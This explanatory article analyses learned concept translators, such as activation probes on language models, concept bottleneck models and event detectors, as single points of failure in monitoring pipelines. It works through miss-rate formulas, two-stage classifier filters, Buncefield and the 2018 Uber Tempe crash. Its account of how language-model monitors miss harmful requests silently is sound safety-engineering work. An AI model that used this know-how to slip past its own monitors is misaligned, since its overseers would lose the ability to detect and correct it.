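# Learned concept translators as single points of failure in AI monitoring

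## What a concept translator does in a monitoring pipeline

A concept translator is a learned component that turns the low-level state of a system into concepts that people can name. For example, it might turn camera pixels into "pedestrian", a neural network's internal activity into "harmful request", or a software agent's logs into "payment approved". Many systems for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) contain a concept translator because their rules, alarms and human reviewers work with named concepts. If all of these depend on the same translator, it is a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone is enough to defeat the protection.

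Emergency braking in a self-driving car shows how the parts fit together. The camera supplies an image, the low-level state x. A neural network g, the translator, takes the image and outputs concepts c = g(x), for example "pedestrian ahead: yes". A check φ then operates on the concepts. Here the check is a rule, "stop if there is a pedestrian ahead", but it could equally be an alarm, a second classifier or a person looking at a screen. Its output is the verdict φ(g(x)), and the verdict leads to a response, in this case braking:

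x → c = g(x) → φ(g(x)) → response

The designers want φ(c\*), where c\* is the true concept, here whether a pedestrian is ahead. The system instead computes φ(g(x)), where g(x) is the network's output for the image x. If the network outputs "no pedestrian" for an image that contains one, the rule φ runs as written and the car keeps going. Testing φ more thoroughly would not help, because the error is in g.

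The system also cannot look up c\* while it is running. In ordinary runtime verification, which checks a running system against a formal specification, a monitor can often get the ground truth directly from the system's state. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that this is not possible for perception. A monitor cannot directly detect that the network has missed an object, reported a ghost object or mistaken a pedestrian for a car. Engineers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a second sensor or the consistency of the output over time.

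### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its decision from those concepts alone. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines a concept as something abstract that people can understand, that many data samples share and that bears directly on the task.

In the standard example, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020), a network g predicts ten clinical variables from a knee x-ray, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing. A second network f uses those ten values to grade the severity of the arthritis, so the grade for an image x is f(g(x)). A radiologist can inspect the ten values before accepting the grade. If a predicted bone spur is really an image artefact, the radiologist corrects that value and f recomputes the grade. The paper therefore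 measures concept accuracy, which compares g(x) with the true concepts, separately from task accuracy, which compares the final grade with the correct one.

The "independent" training method builds in a gap between c\* and g(x). It fits f to concept values that human experts supplied, but in use f receives the values that g predicts. The "sequential" method fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to the errors g usually makes.

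Part of the check can also come from a clinical protocol. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A network estimates the tumour's size in two MRI scans taken at different times. Fixed arithmetic then computes the percentage change and compares it with the thresholds in RANO, the clinical criteria for judging response to treatment. A final classifier assigns the patient to one of four response categories. Under the volume criterion, growth of 40% or more counts as progressive disease. Suppose a tumour grows by 42%, from 10 to 14.2 cubic centimetres. If the network estimates the second volume at 13.8, the arithmetic correctly computes 38% growth from that wrong estimate, and the volume flag for progression stays off.

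Tarek and colleagues also state, as a formal property of the design, that the final prediction has no access to the image once the bottleneck values are fixed. This makes the decision auditable, but it also means that the later stages of the model cannot use the image to correct a wrong measurement, although a clinician who opens the scan still can. Tarek and colleagues add that the property does not make the measurements accurate.

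### Activation probes

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text it processes. An activation probe is a small classifier that engineers train on these activations to detect a concept.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes of this kind for Google's Gemini models. The model processes the user's request as usual, and the probe takes the hidden states from one middle layer and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the concept "cyber-offensive request". If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing with the answer. In the notation above, x is the hidden states, g is the probe together with its threshold, and φ is just the rule that the system intervenes if the concept is present.

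Such a probe is an activation monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a text monitor, in which a second language model reads the first model's inputs and outputs. The paper's probe produces a new score at every token, so an alert can come in the middle of an answer.

The check behind a probe can be more complex than a single comparison. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a classifier estimates, for each token, whether any of a list of "cognitive elements" is present, such as making a threat or processing a payment. The system records which elements have appeared during the conversation and applies Boolean rules to that record. Under one rule against phishing, it refuses if the model is creating content and the content directs someone to click, to grant something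 or to hand over personal information. The effect of a translator error on this rule depends on which concept is wrong. Missing "creating content" prevents the rule from firing, but missing "click" doesn't change the verdict if the classifier still detects "creating content" and "personal information".

### Event detectors and temporal rules

Some rules concern the order of events, such as "no payment before approval." *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the similar example of a refund that may come only after a policy check. A guard that examines one action at a time cannot catch a breach of these rules, because each action is legitimate on its own and only the order is wrong.

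Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators like "until" and "always" to ordinary true-or-false propositions. With p for "a payment occurs" and a for "approval is given", the payment rule becomes

(¬p **U** a) ∨ **G** ¬p

The formula means that either no payment occurs until approval is given, or no payment ever occurs. It specifies the order exactly, but p and a are just letters until something determines when each is true.

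In a monitoring pipeline, the labelling function translates states or histories into the propositions that a formal rule mentions. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), the function takes a single step, consisting of the state before an action, the action and the state after it, and returns the set of propositions that hold. For language models, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith let the function take the whole history of inputs and outputs in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), because a single message may contain only part of the information the rule needs. One of their examples is a customer-service agent that must not ship a product until payment is confirmed. After each exchange, the labelling function returns the propositions that now hold, and the monitor updates the formula and reports "violated", "satisfied" or "not violated or satisfied yet".

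A learned event detector is an imperfect labelling function. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) writes the perfect function as ℒ and the noisy one as ℒ̃, which is the same distinction as between c\* and g(x). When the monitor applies its rule to the detector's output, a missed event can become a false alarm, and a false detection can become a missed violation. If the detector misses a real approval, the monitor raises an alarm over a proper payment. If the detector reports an approval that nobody gave, the monitor lets an improper payment through.

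A labelling function does not have to be learned. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recognises events from fixed patterns in the names of the software tools an agent calls. A name containing "send_money" marks a financial action, and one containing "approve" or "confirm" marks an approval, unless it begins with a read-only prefix such as "get_" or "list_". Anyone can read the patterns and predict what they will match. However, the method needs clear, consistent tool names. If a customer gives approval by saying "fine, go ahead then", the designer will probably want a learned detector.

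### Thresholds and error rates

Most translators produce a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or no. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the translator flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. The table shows invented probe scores for nine requests, four harmful and five benign, and the flags that result from three thresholds.

| Request | True concept | Score | Flag if score > 0.75 | Flag if score > 0.50 | Flag if score > 0.25 |
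|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | harmful | 0.80 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | benign | 0.70 | no | yes | yes |
| D | harmful | 0.60 | no | yes | yes |
| E | benign | 0.40 | no | no | yes |
| F | harmful | 0.30 | no | no | yes |
| G | benign | 0.20 | no | no | no |
| H | benign | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| I | benign | 0.05 | no | no | no |
| True-positive rate | | | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% |
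| False-positive rate | | | 0/5 = 0% | 1/5 = 20% | 2/5 = 40% |

Each of the last three columns gives one possible operating point, the pair of false-positive and true-positive rates a detector has at the threshold in use. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more benign ones.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Four harmful and five benign requests make 20 pairs. The harmful request scores higher in all but three (D against C, F against C and F against E), so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

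A probe can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold the operator uses. Suppose a second probe gives the four harmful requests 0.95, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55 and leaves the benign scores unchanged. It also misranks three pairs, all involving request C, so its AUROC is still 0.85. If the operator tolerates no false positives, the second probe catches one of the four harmful requests, while the first catches two. But at a threshold of 0.50, the second catches all four and the first catches three, each with one false positive.

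How many false positives an operator can tolerate depends on how rare the real cases are and on what happens after a flag. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, the middle threshold in the table would catch about 75 of them and flag about 200,000 benign ones. To limit false positives, Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flags at most 5% of benign validation conversations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% as well as the AUROC. They consider a higher false-positive rate acceptable if a flag only sends the case on for closer analysis without the user noticing.

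### Why designers accept a translator

Some monitors don't need a concept translator. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey, mentions a factory robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor checks this requirement directly from the raw signal, by comparing the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses.

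The car is a harder case because it should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for another moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish the two. A car that stopped for everything would be safe in a narrow sense but nearly useless. Camera pixels contain the information needed to tell pedestrians from vehicles, but nobody can write "avoid the pedestrian" as a condition on raw colour values. Ferreira and colleagues see no alternative to machine learning for supplying the concept of a pedestrian in uncontrolled settings like a street. Medicine has a similar constraint. Tarek and colleagues note that clinicians judge a tumour by comparing measurements, not by reasoning from the individual volume elements of a scan.

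Rules over concepts are also easier to maintain. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that an operator can change a rule without retraining either the model or the detector, that organisations can share rules, and that when a rule fires, the operator can see which concepts triggered it. This last advantage is limited because the operator sees the concepts that the classifier detected, which may not be the ones that were present.

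Cost is another reason to monitor language models with probes. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the expense. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed, and McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use about a million times less computation than medium-sized language-model monitors. Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor for the probe, it reduced the main model's output by 0.6%.

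Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system for Claude models in which a probe screens all traffic and a more powerful classifier examines only the exchanges the probe flags. This system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, object that the learned modules which map sensor data to propositions are often expensive, brittle and semantically misaligned. They instead define conditions by the distance between the current observation and reference observations, all represented as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes. This removes the step of naming a concept, but the rule still depends on a learned representation.

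### The assumption that the state is correct

Safety engineers used monitors long before systems relied on cameras and neural networks to estimate their state. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often assume that the state estimate from perception is correct. That may be a reasonable simplification for a laser rangefinder, but they think it is not for a neural network, and they recommend monitoring the perception function itself.

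The assumption recurs in work on learned concepts and events. *Reward Machines* (2020), which presents a formalism for specifying a learning agent's rewards through events, assumes that the event detectors work perfectly and calls this unrealistic for many real problems. According to *ReCAP* (2026), most methods for acquiring concepts one at a time in concept bottleneck models choose the next concept as if the predictor always returned the true value.

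Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor is sound, assuming a perfect labelling function that never assigns an incorrect proposition and never omits a relevant one. Soundness means that if the monitor reports a violation, no continuation of the conversation could satisfy the rule, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation could break it. The theorem therefore guarantees φ(c\*), and the guarantee applies to φ(g(x)) when g(x) = c\*.

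## When one translator carries every check

Every check that uses the translator's output depends on the condition g(x) = c\*, including checks with no proof behind them. If an operator supplements a monitor with a second alarm and a human reviewer, and both work from g(x), all three checks depend on the translator being right. Safety engineers know this problem from systems without machine learning.

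One such system was the Buncefield fuel depot in England. According to *Buncefield*, the account of the accident by the British regulators in the COMAH Competent Authority, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 on the night of 10 December 2005. A gauge measured the level, and three alarms set at increasing heights relied on its reading. At 3:05 am the gauge stuck. The tank kept filling, but the reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so none could sound. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the valves, but it also failed. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. The vapour exploded just after six and injured more than 40 people.

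The gauge was an ordinary instrument, but it had the same role in the system as a translator. The fuel in the tank was x, the reading was g(x), and each alarm was a rule φ applied to the reading.

### Single points, common causes and weakest links

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. According to the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a single-point fault is one that no safety mechanism covers and that directly violates a safety goal. At the strictest of its four safety levels, the standard sets a target of at least 99% on its metric for how well a design covers such faults. That metric is for hardware, and a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when every circuit works, so a good score gives little information about translator errors.

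ISO 26262, *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements resulting directly from one event or root cause. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* quotes a narrower definition from IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives. Under that definition, the failures must be concurrent, affect separate channels and lead to system failure. ISO distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another's. A translator error that spreads to the checks looks more like a cascade if the checks are separate elements, and more like a common cause if each channel is "translator plus check". Either way, the failures are dependent, so multiplying their individual probabilities does not give the probability of their happening together.

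A common cause can disable several safeguards at once without being a single point of failure. At Buncefield, the stuck gauge disabled three alarms, but the design included a separate switch that would have closed the valves if it had worked. The gauge became a single point of failure only because the switch was already out of action.

The weakest link in a chain is the part most likely to fail. When every part has to work (camera, translator, rule, brakes), every part is a single point of failure, whether or not it is the weakest link. If the translator misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the brakes fail one time in 1,000, the brakes are the weakest link, but a translator error is still enough to cause a collision.

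Engineers often express the extent of common-cause failure with the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause. A channel's failure rate λ then splits into an independent part, (1−β)λ, and a common part, βλ. For two identical channels, either of which is enough to protect the system, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that both fail when needed as roughly

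[(1−β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay unnoticed between tests, and τ is the time between tests. With λτ = 0.02 and β = 10%, the independent term is about 0.0001 and the common term is 0.001, so common causes contribute about nine-tenths of the total. The common term stays the same with three channels of which two must work. IEC 61508 includes a 37-question checklist for estimating β. It gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic that processes signals and from 1% to 10% for sensors.

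### A test for a single point of failure

Engineers can test whether a translator is a single point of failure by corrupting only its output and checking whether any remaining barrier still responds. For the emergency braking system, they could put a dummy in front of the car and force the network's output to "no pedestrian". If nothing slows the car, the translator is a single point of failure for this hazard. Other alarms that use the same output don't help, because they receive the corrupted value too.

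The test has to be run on the system as it stands. On a drawing of Tank 912, the separate switch would have responded to a stuck gauge, but the installed switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and never fitted it, and none of the site's staff knew it was needed. Contractors tested the switch periodically, but the lever was unsecured afterwards.

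### The miss floor

Suppose a dangerous event occurs. With probability m, the translator misses it, and then every check that needs the concept misses it too. With probability 1−m, the translation is correct, and check i still misses the event with probability qᵢ, independently of the other checks. The probability that all n checks miss is

P = m + (1−m) · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

The second term can't be negative, so P is never less than m. This holds even if the checks' own errors are correlated, because independence matters only for the product. A "miss" includes any translation that hides the danger, such as a false report that a customer gave approval.

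The table gives P when m = 0.05 and each check misses 10% of correctly translated events. In the right-hand column, each check has its own translator with the same m, and the translators err independently. A single check then misses an event with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and all n checks miss it with probability 0.145ⁿ.

| Number of checks | One shared translator | A separate translator for each check |
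|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.0595 | 0.0210 |
| 3 | 0.0510 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 0.0501 | 0.0004 |

With three checks, the shared design misses about 17 times as many events. Adding a fourth check removes less than 2% of its remaining misses, while halving m removes almost half. But the right-hand column is optimistic, because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes.

The example also corresponds to a rather high beta factor. A single check misses 14.5% of events, and the shared translator accounts for 5 of those percentage points, or about 34% of the misses. The IEC checklist gives sensors a beta factor of at most 10%. The comparison is loose, since β normally describes equipment that breaks over time, while m describes errors on individual events.

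Reliability engineers have long used this formula. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a paper on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Sakharov (2026) writes the probability that two barriers both fail as q_cc + (1−q_cc)q₁q₂, where q_cc is the probability that a common cause defeats both. Sakharov offers the formula as an illustration and notes that even a small q_cc can dominate the total when independent failures are rare. Zio (2025) gives an extreme case in a lecture. If each component fails with probability 0.2, putting 15 in parallel brings the calculated failure probability below the target of 10⁻¹⁰. But if all 15 share a power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁵, the true failure probability is at least 100,000 times the target.

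How much the floor matters depends on how m compares with the product of the q's. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assigns failure rates to a self-driving car's perception and to its driving policy, including the safety monitors. In its experiments, perception failures were rare, so most of the risk came from the policy failing after perception had detected the hazard correctly and in time. Similarly, if m = 0.0001 and the checks together miss 1% of correctly translated events, the translator accounts for only about 1% of the misses. It would still be a single point of failure, but an engineer with limited time should work on the checks first.

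*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) makes the opposite simplification, assuming that the system behaves optimally whenever perception is right. This sets the downstream misses to zero and leaves P = m. Both results follow from the chosen rates, so telling which is closer to a particular system requires measuring m and the q's on it.

### Two-stage filters

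A two-stage filter also produces a floor, even when its stages don't share an input. Anthropic's version combines a probe, which takes little compute, with a larger, stronger classifier. The classifier may read the full conversation, so it doesn't depend on the probe's concepts the way a rule does, but it receives only the conversations the probe flags.

If the first stage misses harmful requests with probability m and the second misses a share s of those it receives, the filter as a whole misses

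m + (1−m)s

This is the earlier formula with a single check. With m = 0.05 and s = 0.01, the filter misses 5.95% of harmful requests. The same second stage would miss about 1% if it examined all the traffic, assuming the requests that the probe misses are no harder for it to catch than the others. If the probe still screened requests first, a perfect second stage would only lower the filter's miss rate to 5%.

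The second stage does reduce false alarms. If the probe flags 5% of benign requests and the second stage clears all but 2% of those, the filter wrongly stops one benign request in a thousand. The operator also pays to run the expensive classifier on only a small part of the traffic. These are good reasons to build a two-stage filter, but the second stage doesn't provide another chance to catch a harmful request, because both stages have to flag a request for the filter to catch it.

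The operator can lower m by lowering the first threshold, which sends more traffic to the second stage. In the earlier nine-request example, the lowest threshold catches every harmful request, but the second stage must examine twice as many benign requests as at the middle threshold. The first threshold therefore limits how many harmful requests the second stage can catch.

### Why the dependence is easy to overlook

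Sakharov warns that nobody can judge a set of barriers by counting them. A barrier's independence depends on what it shares with the others. At the collider, for instance, monitors that measure quite different physical quantities may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. An architecture diagram with separate boxes for an alarm, a shield and a human reviewer can likewise appear to show three layers of protection even if all three rely on one component.

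Checks can also be connected through the organisations that install and maintain them. Rausand and Lundteigen list common software, procedures and maintenance staff among the coupling factors, the features that expose several items to the same cause of failure. At Buncefield, the same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the "independent" switch. The shared contractor did not make one fault cause the other, but a diagram of the tank would not have shown the connection.

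Experienced engineers underestimate dependence too. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They suggest beta factors between 11% and 20% for the main equipment groups, where the industry's handbook had used 5% to 7%. For gas detectors, the figure rose from 7% to 15%. They conclude that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

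Formal proofs can hide the dependence in another way, because they are stated in terms of concepts. One example is shielding for reinforcement learning, in which a program called a shield blocks a learning agent's unsafe actions or replaces them with safe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the original work on the method, computes the shield in advance from an abstraction (a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action) and a safety rule written in temporal logic.

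Their running example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. While the inlet valve is open, up to two litres flow in every second, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The shield therefore has to account for later inflow, and it blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

The correctness theorem concerns sequences of the form

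(f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), (f(s₂), a₂), …

where s is the true state, a is the action and f is an observer function that maps states to labels. In every run that the environment, the shield and the learner can produce together, this sequence satisfies the safety rule. The theorem assumes that the engineers already have an abstraction and that it is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment can do.

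Suppose now that a learned translator supplies the label, and it gives the level as 60 litres when the tank holds 97. The shield lets the agent open the valve, and six more litres may flow in and overflow the tank. As long as the labelled level stays within bounds, the sequence of labels still satisfies the rule, and the proof remains valid because it covers only the labels.

A less plausible error would be a jump in the reported level from 50 to 90 litres in a second, which the abstraction rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues count such cases as wins for the shield, because it only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. Their simplified construction merges all these cases into one "paradise state" from which the shield can never lose, so a shield in this state permits every action. They note that reaching such a state is evidence that the abstraction was incorrect. An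 engineer could therefore attach an alarm to it, but the shield itself outputs only the list of permitted actions. Some later shields allow for perception error explicitly.

### Testing the argument's premises

The claim that a translator is a single point of failure rests on three premises:

1. The checks read only the translator's output.
2. The translator's errors are not visible to the checks.
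3. No other barrier exists.

If all three are true, a translator error alone defeats the protection. Each of them is false in some real designs.

A clinician who opens the brain scan instead of relying on the network's measurements provides a check outside the translator. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an automated version for vehicles, in which a verifiable safety component works alongside a learned one and can counter its faults before they reach the rest of the system. The safety component may also use the output of a different learned function, such as lane detection. The paper proves that this preserves the safety guarantee if the two learned functions are independent, but the guarantee doesn't cover failures of lane detection. The paper argues that the car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway. That seems fair, though the design still leaves one translator as a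 single point of failure while removing another.

**Errors that leave evidence.** Guerin and colleagues study monitors designed to detect when a perception network's output is wrong. If such a monitor catches a share d of the translator's misses and the system then moves to a safe state, the floor falls from m to m(1−d). With m = 0.05 and d = 0.8, it falls to 0.01. Guerin and colleagues call the remaining danger the residual hazard, and separately measure how much the monitor's interventions interfere with the system's normal work. They caution that a monitor's performance with one network and setting may not carry over to another.

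The Buncefield depot had enough information to detect the gauge's error, but none of the three alarms used it. The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and the site's defect log did not record the problem. A flat reading on a tank that is filling is also suspicious in itself. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm over such a mismatch. According to the European Commission, a similar function that compared the intended movement of fuel with the measured one was already installed, but apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912.

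**Barriers that need no translation.** Some barriers work without identifying the danger. At the Large Hadron Collider, certain beam failures develop too fast for any detector to trigger a response, so absorbers and collimators are permanently positioned to intercept the beam. Such a barrier may limit the harm without preventing the accident. The walls around Tank 912 were meant to contain spilled petrol. They could not have stopped the tank from overflowing, and they also leaked. In a language-model service, the model's own trained refusals are another barrier, at least for the requests it would refuse.

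A barrier may cover one hazard and not another, so each hazard has to be checked separately. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the share of critical hazards that have a safety barrier independent of the robot's learned policy. Such barriers include a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit and an independently enforced speed restriction.

But a barrier that works without the policy can still depend on the translator. Suppose a robot has ten critical hazards, and seven of them have a barrier that works without the policy, so the measure is 70%. If three of those seven barriers are stops triggered by the same camera network that the policy uses, only four hazards have a barrier that would respond when the network is wrong. The network is a single point of failure for the other six unless something detects the error.

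## Silent failure: two road accidents

A silent failure is one after which the system still reports normal operation. If the camera cable in the emergency braking system comes loose, the computer receives no image, reports a fault and hands control to the driver, so the failure is detected. If the network mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, its output is wrong but the car still brakes. If the network outputs "no pedestrian" when there is one, the car drives on with every indicator normal, and the failure is silent.

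In the earlier notation, an answer is wrong if g(x) ≠ c\*. The protection fails if the verdict is also wrong, meaning φ(g(x)) ≠ φ(c\*). The failure is silent if nothing signals the error in time for anyone to act. The time limit matters because some kind of alert eventually went out in both of the crashes described here.

People usually notice false alarms. When a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, it jolts its passengers, and the engineers hear about it. A detector that fails open, letting through what it should flag, gives nobody a reason to complain until someone gets hurt. Engineers therefore hear more about false alarms than about misses, and they may design against the errors they hear about.

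### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a log of the system's output in the last seconds before the crash.

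The system labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that label and from the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the system counted such an object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. The labels and predicted paths correspond to g(x). The check φ was a rule that changed the car's plan if a predicted path crossed the car's path.

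| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
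| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | registers an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away. For the next four seconds, every path the system predicted for her stayed out of the car's lane. The car slowed from about 45 to 44 mph during this time, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to pass her, assuming she was standing still. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

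Uber had programmed the system to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, which it defined as a situation that called for deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert during that second. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, 0.2 seconds after the alert.

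The system reported no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip. If it detected a sensor error, or a fault such as a problem with data recording, it was designed to disengage the automation and sound an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the final seconds before the crash, the alert came too late for her to use it.

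### Three faults behind the wrong path

The system switched its label for the woman between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never labelled her a pedestrian. The car had a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras. The system combined their data into a single label and path for each object, so the extra sensors provided no separate check on the label.

Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using that object's tracking history. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the sensors had been following the woman for three seconds. But her label had just changed to "bicycle", so the system ignored her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay where she was. A tenth of a second later, with the label still "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along the lane. She was walking across it, which her earlier positions would have shown whatever the label.

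**The system assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.** It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross the road, but only from observed movement and only if it kept the "pedestrian" label continuously. The system's vocabulary included the concept of a pedestrian, but the system did not account for the possibility that one might be crossing there. The NTSB notes that Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers and that its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

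Correcting only one of these faults might not have helped. Adding a jaywalking goal would have made no difference that night, because the system never applied the pedestrian label. Keeping the tracking history might have been enough even with the wrong labels, although the assumption that bicycles follow their lane would have biased the prediction against a crossing. The loss of tracking history would also be easy to miss in testing, because it appears only when a label changes during a sequence. An engineer who scores labels one image at a time can measure how often they are wrong but would not see this loss.

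### Whether the translator was a single point of failure in Tempe

The probable cause the NTSB named was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation, not the labels. She failed to monitor them because her phone, which was streaming a television show, was distracting her. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

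The NTSB also blamed an inadequate safety culture at Uber's automated driving division. The division had no dedicated safety manager and rarely reviewed video of its operators. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have been another barrier. It had its own radar and camera, but it switched off automatically when Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these are best-case results, but track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing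 organisation, also found that the system would avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or greatly reduce the speed of impact.

The test from the previous section is to corrupt only the translator's output and see whether any remaining barrier responds. If the operator had been attentive or the factory braking had been switched on, one probably would have. On the night of the crash, the operator was inattentive and the braking was off. Much like the stuck gauge at Buncefield, the translator was one of several barriers that failed, and it became a single point of failure because the others were already out of action.

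But the operator was not a fully independent safeguard. Though she could see the road without the translator, her attention probably depended on how well the automation usually worked. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and detect its failures less often when failures are rare. Suppose a translator misses one hazard in 100 and the supervisor misses one in ten of those, so together they miss one in 1,000. Engineers then improve the translator until it misses one in 1,000. The combined rate would fall to one in 10,000 if the supervisor stayed as attentive, but only to one in 2,000 if the supervisor relaxed and missed half of the hazards the translator missed.

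Most of Uber's fixes made the system less dependent on correct labels. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, accounted for jaywalking, and no longer held back braking in an emergency. It also braked hard to reduce the force of a crash it could not avoid. Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's automatic braking system could stay enabled, returned to using two operators per car, and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds.

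Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The system labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it, which prevented the collision. The simulation tested the changes together, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Uber also reported that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

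### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

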